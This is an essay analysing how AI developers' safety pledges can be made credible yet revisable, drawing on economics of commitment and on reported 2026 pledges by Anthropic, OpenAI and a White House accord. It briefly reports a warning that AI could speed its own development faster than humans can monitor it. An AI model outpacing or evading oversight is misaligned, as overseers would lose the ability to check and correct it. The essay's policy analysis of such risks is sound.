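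Once the houses are there, the levee costs less than the flood, so a sensible government builds it. Families foresee this and move in, and the country spends 12 to protect something worth 10. If they believed the government would never build the levee, they would expect to lose 15 to flooding for a benefit of 10 and would stay away. The government has made the best available decision at each point and is still worse off than if it had been unable to build levees.

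Economists call this time inconsistency, and the Nobel Prize (2004) committee described it as the key insight of the 1977 paper. Patents raise the same problem. Once a drug has been invented, the public would benefit most if every manufacturer could copy it, but a government that allowed this would get fewer new drugs.

Larkfield, the hypothetical AI company, might promise to withdraw any model that proved dangerous and then fail to do it. If hospitals expect Larkfield never to cut them off, they will rely on the model without keeping a backup. Withdrawing it would then do so much harm that Larkfield leaves it running. If hospitals believed the promise, they would keep a backup, which would make the promise easier to keep. This argument doesn't support a pledge that doesn't change anyone's plans, although such a pledge might still help a company resist its own temptations.

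Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be simple enough that anyone could notice a breach, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress pass rules for taxes and money that would take effect only after two years. The exception for emergencies matters because nobody can write a rule for every event. For this reason, Halac and Yared, who study limits on government borrowing, conclude that some discretion may be best.

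### Putting off the commitment itself

A government that hasn't adopted a rule this year can usually still adopt it next year. Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, worked out what difference this makes to a central bank. Promising zero inflation stops the bank from inflating too much, but also from cushioning the economy in an unusual year. In their numerical example, a bank that had to choose once and for all would always choose the rule, but one that can commit later does better to wait in the roughly 30% of years when the economy has suffered a large shock.

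A 10% increase in the variance of the shocks raises that share to about 35%. The delays are usually short, though, and the bank has only about a 1 in 400 chance of going five years without committing.

When adopting a rule and abandoning it both involve some loss, the same reasoning favours keeping a rule already in place. The bank should put up with a moderately bad year under its rule, because restoring the rule after abandoning it would mean another loss. So two companies that face the same facts may reasonably act differently if only one of them has already made a pledge.

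In this model, the bank can commit next year on the same terms as today. An AI company may not be able to, so waiting is safer while the temptation is still some way off.

### A minimum, with freedom above it

Someone who expects both to learn something useful and to be tempted can restrict some of her later choices and leave others open. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies a saver in this position. She will later learn how badly she needs money, but by then she will also care too little about the future. If an outsider could check her needs, she could sign a contract that let her spend more only when the need was real, but she is the only one who knows what her needs are.

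Suppose she has 100 to divide between now and later. Money now may matter anywhere from half as much to one and a half times as much as money later, with every value in between equally likely. When she decides, she counts the future at only 80% of its true worth. If doubling her spending is worth the same to her however much she already spends, she should save 67 when money now matters least and 40 when it matters most.

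So if she wants to save less than 40, temptation must be the reason, because no real need would justify it, and a minimum of 40 does no harm. The best minimum is slightly higher, at 44. It makes her save 4 too much when her need is greatest, but it stops her from saving too little when her need is only a bit above average. It binds about half the time, and otherwise she chooses freely. If she counted the future at only 60%, the best minimum would rise to 48 and bind about 86% of the time.

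Amador and colleagues found that a simple minimum is the best rule exactly when greater needs don't become rare too quickly. In the 80% example, a need that is 1% greater can be at most about 6% less common. Where this condition fails, the saver can do better by also ruling out some middle choices. She might then have to choose between ordinary spending and a much larger amount, with nothing in between to choose when she is mildly tempted.

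In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov later corrected two of the original paper's results. They showed that the best arrangement can include "money-burning", a penalty that benefits nobody, even when the need is greatest.

In the same way, a company's board could set the smallest acceptable safety budget and let managers decide the rest. Managers know better than the board how urgent the product work is, but they may exaggerate it. Similarly, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

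### When does a pledge pay?

A minimum is less useful for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release a model before outside testers have finished. Suppose Larkfield pledges to wait. There is a 30% chance that the pledge makes sense and that Larkfield would wrongly have released early without it, in which case the pledge prevents a loss of 100. There is also a chance *e* that the pledge's premise is false, perhaps because the tests measure nothing useful, and then keeping the pledge causes a loss of 100. Otherwise Larkfield would have waited anyway, and the pledge makes no difference.

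The pledge is worth 0.3 × 100 − 100*e* on average, where *e* is the chance that its premise is false. Larkfield gains 10 if that chance is 20% and loses 10 if it is 40%. It breaks even at 30%.

Now suppose Larkfield can leave the pledge by paying 50. If the premise is false, it loses 50 instead of 100. If a temptation is worth less than 50, Larkfield keeps the pledge. If a temptation is worth more, Larkfield pays to leave and gives in, which leaves it 50 worse off than if it had never made the pledge. Suppose four temptations in five are worth less than 50. The pledge then saves 100 with probability 0.24 and wastes 50 with probability 0.06, so its expected value is 21 − 50*e*.

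| Chance that the premise is false | Firm pledge | Pledge with an exit price of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +20 | +16 |
| 20% | +10 | +11 |
| 30% | 0 | +6 |
| 40% | −10 | +1 |

A pledge with an exit price is worth making as long as the chance of a false premise is below 42%. Below 18%, a firm pledge is better, because Larkfield would lose more by buying its way out of good pledges than it would save by escaping bad ones. If a third or more of the temptations are worth over 50, the exit price is never the best choice, and Larkfield should make either a firm pledge or none. Anthropic's 2023 pledge, which depended on several forecasts, probably belonged in the lower half of the table.

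When leaving a pledge has a price, a company's decision to leave depends on how much it would gain, not on whether its reason is good. If a single contract were worth 500, Larkfield would pay 50 and break a sensible pledge. If the pledge rested on a false premise but cost only 40 to keep, Larkfield would keep it for no purpose. A fixed price also deters a company less as it grows, since a penalty that mattered when a release was worth 30 matters little when it is worth 300.

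It also matters who receives the money. If the 50 pays for something equally valuable, such as public safety research, Larkfield still loses it but society doesn't. The pledge would then be worth 24 to society as a whole, no matter how likely the premise was to be false. The usual penalty for leaving an AI pledge is embarrassment, which doesn't fund anything.

Setting a very high penalty for breaking a pledge might mean getting no pledge at all. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, identify this penalty as a key reason policymakers avoid strong commitments.

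### Will people leave when they should?

The table assumes that Larkfield leaves whenever keeping the pledge would cost more than 50. People often persist longer than that. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive with $10 million of research money to give to one of a company's two divisions. Half chose the division themselves, and the rest learned that someone else had chosen it. All of them then read how the chosen division had done and divided another $20 million between the two.

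Students whose own choice had gone badly gave that division about $13 million, while those who had inherited a bad choice gave it about $9.4 million, close to what students gave when the first investment had gone well. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. In a 2012 meta-analysis of several decades of research, Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found that being responsible for the original decision makes people more likely to persist, though many other things influence them too. Much of this evidence comes from imaginary investments, so it is a poor guide to how much a real board would overspend.

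If Larkfield's leaders were so attached to their pledge that they kept it in half the cases where they should leave it, the company would lose an average of 75 instead of 50 when the premise was false. At a 40% chance of error, it would lose 9 on average under the pledge with an exit price, almost as much as under the firm one. But escalation can also be a reason to make a pledge. A company that has spent heavily on a model may press on despite warnings, and a limit set beforehand might help it stop.

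People with discretion also tend to find reasons for doing what suits them. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, students could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About 74% chose the equal split. Other students didn't know whether taking the $6 would hurt or help the stranger. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but about 44% didn't. When taking the $6 did hurt the stranger, only 38% of the students in this second group chose the equal split. A company that decides for itself how hard to look for dangerous abilities in its AI models has a similar opportunity to avoid learning about harm.

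Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people the same documents about a motorcycle accident and asked them to settle the lawsuit. Some knew which side they were on before they read the documents. Their predictions of what a judge would award differed by about $18,500, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. When people learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $7,000 and 6% of the pairs failed to settle. This is a good reason to agree on what would count as a dangerous test result before anyone has seen the results or promised the model to a customer.

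Suppose Larkfield could leave its pledge without penalty whenever it judged the premise false. If it judged honestly, the pledge would save 30 on average with no loss. If it talked itself into leaving in half the cases where it was tempted, the pledge would still be worth 15, more than either column of the table at a 20% chance of error. The students in Dana's experiment chose the fair option about half as often when they had an excuse not to know. But they were playing for a dollar, and a company with billions at stake might deceive itself far more often.

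### Which numbers can people in AI estimate?

A company can estimate the cost of delay fairly well, because it knows roughly what it expects to earn from a release and what each week of testing costs. It can also estimate how often the premises of its pledges are likely to fail by comparing its old forecasts with what happened, but that record will usually be short. If four of its last ten forecasts were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 12% and 74%, a range too wide to show whether a firm pledge is worth making.

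The company is badly placed to estimate how often it would wrongly give in, because the people making the estimate are the ones who would be tempted. Outsiders can look at how often it has cut testing short before a launch or missed its own safety deadlines. That record is some evidence of how the company handles small temptations, but weaker evidence of how it would handle one larger than any it has faced.

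The harm that a pledge would prevent is the hardest quantity to estimate, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to average. Yet the decision depends heavily on it. In Larkfield's case, if the harm avoided were 1,000 instead of 100, a firm pledge would be worthwhile even if its premise were more likely false than true. If the harm were 10, the pledge would be worthwhile only if the chance of a false premise were below 3%. Much of the harm would fall on the public, while the company would bear most of the cost of waiting. A company and a government could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the company should bind itself.

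A company can sometimes predict whether it will learn anything by waiting. If a trial is due to report in six months, the company knows when the results will arrive and what question they are meant to answer. The results may still be inconclusive, as when Anthropic's large randomised trial left Anthropic without compelling evidence either way. But no one can say when researchers will find a reliable way to tell that a model has become dangerous, so a company that delays its pledge until then may wait indefinitely.

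A board that can't agree on the numbers can still ask what would have to be true for the pledge to be worth making. If its members think that breaking the pledge would do about as much harm as keeping it needlessly, they only have to decide whether they are more likely to be tempted to break a good pledge or to have made a mistaken one.

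## Can a pledge be made revisable without becoming empty?

A board that fears both breaking a good pledge and keeping a bad one can decide in advance how the pledge may change. Governments have put such terms in treaties for decades, but they have also found ways around many of them.

### Paying to leave

An escape clause sets out when the maker of a pledge may suspend it and what they must do in return. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade had one that let a government temporarily raise tariffs if a surge of imports seriously harmed one of its industries. The government was supposed to compensate the exporting countries, which could otherwise retaliate.

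Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner used a formal model in 2001 to explain why governments want escape clauses. A government that signs a trade agreement can't foresee how hard its own industries will press for protection. Suppose the agreement's future is worth 50 to it, and ignoring the agreement for a year is worth 5 in an ordinary year and 60 in a rare bad one. Without an escape clause, the government complies in ordinary years but permanently breaks the agreement in a bad one, because 60 is more than 50. If it can suspend the agreement for a year by giving up 20, it will do so only in a bad year, when it gains 40 and keeps the agreement.

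The price in this example has to be between 5 and 50, because the government would suspend the agreement every year if it were lower and break the agreement rather than pay if it were higher.

The upper limit matters for AI companies because most of them can leave a pledge by rewriting it. However large a penalty Larkfield, the hypothetical AI company, attaches to its escape clause, it will revise the pledge instead if the embarrassment of doing so is less than the penalty. A policy therefore has to make revision at least as hard as escape. Anthropic's policy didn't, and in 2026 the company replaced the policy instead of waiting to use its escape clause.

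Governments also found an easier way out of their commitments under the 1947 agreement. Instead of raising tariffs and offering compensation, they pressed exporters to limit their own sales "voluntarily", as the United States did with Japanese cars in 1981. New trade rules banned such deals in 1995.

### Admitting that it isn't safe

When METR introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, it proposed different conditions for departing from a pledge. A developer could go on building more capable models past its own limits if it thought the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using this exception and that its scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to make clear that AI systems, including its own,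 posed immediate catastrophic risks.

As a penalty, such an admission has two advantages over a fine. It gives governments a warning they can act on, and it becomes more severe as the company grows, because a company with more customers and shareholders has more to lose.

Karnofsky now thinks this proposal relied too much on tests of dangerous capabilities, because a developer may be unable for a long time to show either that its model is safe or that it is dangerous. He also thinks METR overestimated how willing policymakers would be to treat AI as dangerous until someone proved it safe. He would now tone down the language about immediate and unacceptable risk.

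His objection is much stronger against the admission's claim of immediate catastrophic danger than against its claim that the developer can no longer show its models are safe. An engineer who thinks a bridge has a 5% chance of collapsing can honestly say that it isn't safe, but not that it is about to fall. Similarly, a developer with inconclusive tests could truthfully tell a government, "We can no longer show that our models are safe, and we are continuing anyway," but it would overstate its evidence by announcing an immediate catastrophic danger.

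The milder admission is also easier to make, and people might stop paying attention if a company repeated it every quarter for three years. It would be harder to treat as a formality if the company also had to say what evidence was missing and set a date by which it would try to get it.

### Dates, partners and notice

A pledge with an expiry date ends unless its maker renews it, whereas one with a review date stays in force until its maker changes it. Either date shortens the period over which the maker must predict whether the pledge's premise will hold. A premise with a 15% chance of failing in any year has a 56% chance of failing within five years.

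Expiry dates are easy to game. If Larkfield's promise of outside testing runs out on 30 June, Larkfield can plan a risky release for July. It could prevent this by applying any change only to models it hasn't started training, so it must decide before it knows how tempting it will be to release a particular model without outside testing. It would also need a rule about what counts as a new model.

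Making a pledge conditional on what others do protects a careful company, but it can leave the pledge with no effect. If Larkfield promises to pause once all five of its rivals do, and each has an independent 80% chance of pausing, there is only a 33% chance that the promise takes effect. If three of the five are enough, the chance rises to 94%, but up to two rivals could then carry on, and they may be the most reckless.

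A condition also gives power to whoever can fulfil it. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could take effect only once industrialised countries accounting for 55% of the industrialised world's 1990 emissions had ratified it. After the United States withdrew, the others couldn't reach 55% without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, months after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

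A notice period lets the maker of a pledge leave for any reason, but not immediately. If Larkfield had to announce six months ahead that it was dropping outside testing, its customers could look for another supplier and its staff could object while there was still time to change the decision. A company can weaken this by giving notice long before it wants to leave. North Korea gave the required three months' notice of leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it had only one more day to wait. Making unused notices lapse would prevent this.

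### Promising a procedure, and letting outsiders judge

A company can more safely promise actions than results. Larkfield can promise that outside testers will spend a month on every model, but it can't know that they will find nothing wrong. The obvious way to game such a promise is to run the tests and ignore the results. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries about this with testing and auditing, since the leading developers already test their models and let outsiders test them. He asks what would give the results "teeth". Larkfield could promise that a failed test stops the release until its board explains in writing why the release should go ahead.

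An outside judge can decide whether the conditions for suspending a pledge have been met. But judges make mistakes, and more of their approvals are wrong when many of the requests are weak. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time and only 10 of every 100 requests are justified. She approves 8 of those 10 and 18 of the other 90, so more than two thirds of the suspensions she allows are unjustified. If a price deters enough weak requests that half of the remaining ones are justified, only a fifth of the suspensions are unjustified. An escape clause therefore works better with both a judge and a price.

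Judges can also be slow. The United States raised tariffs on steel imports in March 2002, citing the WTO's version of the escape clause. WTO judges made their final ruling against the tariffs in November 2003, and President Bush lifted them the next month, before the European Union was due to retaliate. By then, the tariffs had protected American steelmakers for about twenty months.

In AI, the main difficulty is access. In September 2026 Amodei admitted that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Between August and October, METR spent eleven weeks inside the company studying how fast its models were improving. But according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR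 had found most informative.

### What the companies promised in autumn 2026

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposes principles for a law and describes steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily and hoped "to formalize over time".

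As a first step, Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no security incident caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Smaller-scale research has continued, and dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to working on safety and security, as UA.News reported in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

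Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It intends to resume when it is better at spotting misuse. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable, though the wait does not apply to safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented these voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

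In September Anthropic had also promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). By the end of November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more ambitious proposal on 22 November. He wanted developers to commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) notes that he gave neither a first limit nor a starting date. Pachocki warned that, as soon as 2027, AI could speed up its own development faster than researchers learn to monitor it.

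Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely pieces, so lower is better. Pachocki acknowledged that developers calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. One difference is how they cut text into pieces. Suppose two models each give a 100-word passage a probability of 1 in 2³⁰⁰. If one developer cuts the passage into 100 pieces, its model's perplexity is 2³, or 8. If the other cuts it into 150, its model's perplexity is 2², or 4, even though both models predicted the passage equally well.

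Developers could avoid this problem by measuring uncertainty per letter on a text they all agreed to use. But a model can become more dangerous through later training or better tools without predicting text any better. This is presumably why Pachocki wants other measurements too.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported such limits on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and that the first test focus on whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI will publish its own progress on perplexity, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The two men also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

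The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, is about procedure. Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is voluntary and has no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. On 3 December the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on the board committees is softer, in that the companies "will aim to" have them meet by the end of January (CNA, 2026).

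| Pledge | What it binds | For how long | Who can check | What releases the maker | Forecast it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | The start of pretraining | At least six weeks | Evaluators, if Anthropic lets them | Anthropic's own satisfaction | Weeks are enough to improve security and alignment |
| Anthropic's release pause | General release of new frontier models | No date | Anyone can see a release | Anthropic's judgement that it can spot misuse | Detection will improve soon |
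| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of each new model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Evaluators, if Anthropic lets them | Anthropic ends the experiment | Two weeks is enough to learn something useful |
| Embedded evaluators | Access to Anthropic and OpenAI | "Ongoing" | The evaluators | No stated terms; the companies control access | Outsiders can see enough without exposing trade secrets |
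| Pachocki's common limits | Nothing yet | Until the monitoring milestone | Undecided | Reaching the milestone | Perplexity tracks danger, and monitoring catches up |
| Altman and Brockman's statement | Publication of OpenAI's perplexity | No date | Anyone can see whether OpenAI publishes, but not whether the figures are right | No stated terms | Rivals will accept common standards |
| White House Accord | Teams, auditors, standards and board reviews | First steps due by 31 December and 31 January | Auditors that each company hires | No legal penalty for leaving | Companies can find auditors and agree on standards in time |

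The promise of embedded evaluators matters more than its place in the table suggests, because the evaluators are the only outsiders likely to see whether Anthropic keeps its two promises about training and research. thezvi says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving its evaluators full employee-like access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. If he is right, outsiders have to trust the companies on the other promises too.

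### Too loose

*Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, will see the new one, or has a say in when the delay ends. One partial check is that Anthropic, before it listed its shares, told investors in a filing of 26 October that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A company can face legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus, so even this critic believes that Anthropic moved something.

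The filing also shows that Anthropic had made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei's essay. The pledge to delay therefore mostly describes what Anthropic was already doing, which makes it believable but means it commits the company to little new. The promise to extend the delay does concern future conduct, but it depends entirely on Anthropic's opinion of its own progress.

It may not have slowed much down either. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks that estimate is slightly too low. He expects more from the 14-day wait, which would push back full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all office work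 by about four, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. These figures come from the project's own forecasting model and are very uncertain, but it makes sense that a short wait repeated for every AI model would add up to more than a single delay to one stage of training.

Lifland would go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes AI can be built safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out he was wrong. This gap is serious given the long period of inconclusive evidence that Karnofsky describes. METR's clause would have required a developer in that position to admit something before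 continuing, whereas Amodei's promise lets Anthropic continue, without any admission, until he changes his mind.

The OpenAI statement binds its makers even less. Altman and Brockman named no threshold, timetable or enforcer. Altman called the main proposal "a high-level idea", and both men accepted that interpreting common standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

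### Too rigid

Critics on the other side mostly object to the law that Amodei wants, which would turn some of these experiments into rules. The 14-day wait before a much more capable model can help improve later ones would become 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it further. The law would also let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei spends pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the companies with the most lawyers to write the rules and keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But Amodei does want officials to follow a defined administrative process so that they can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power, but thinks disputed judgement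 calls are unavoidable because the science of assessing AI risk is weak.

The complaint about newcomers is harder to answer. Amodei's law would apply only to companies at the frontier, but a company trying to get there would have to pay for testers, evaluators and a 90-day wait with far less money than Anthropic has. UA.News reports that the economist Alex Tabarrok doubts Anthropic is capturing its regulators, because he thinks companies usually do that slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are arguing about AI in public.

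A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, it would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars of damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Officials would have had to show that a model was dangerous, which Karnofsky thinks may be impossible for a long time. A company that used the same test for its own pledge would hardly ever have to act on the pledge.

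Rivals can also make a firm pledge hard to keep. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had promised in November to wait until its security met a fixed standard, and meeting it had turned out to take a year, the company would have faced the same choice that ended its 2023 pledge.

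Anthropic could still make the 14-day wait firmer without making it permanent. It could commit to the experiment for one year, record which research jobs use each new model, and let the embedded evaluators read that record and publish what they find. It could also promise 60 days' notice before shortening the wait or widening the exemption for safety work. If the wait proved useless, Anthropic could drop it, but would have to give its reasons while people who had seen the record could still dispute them.
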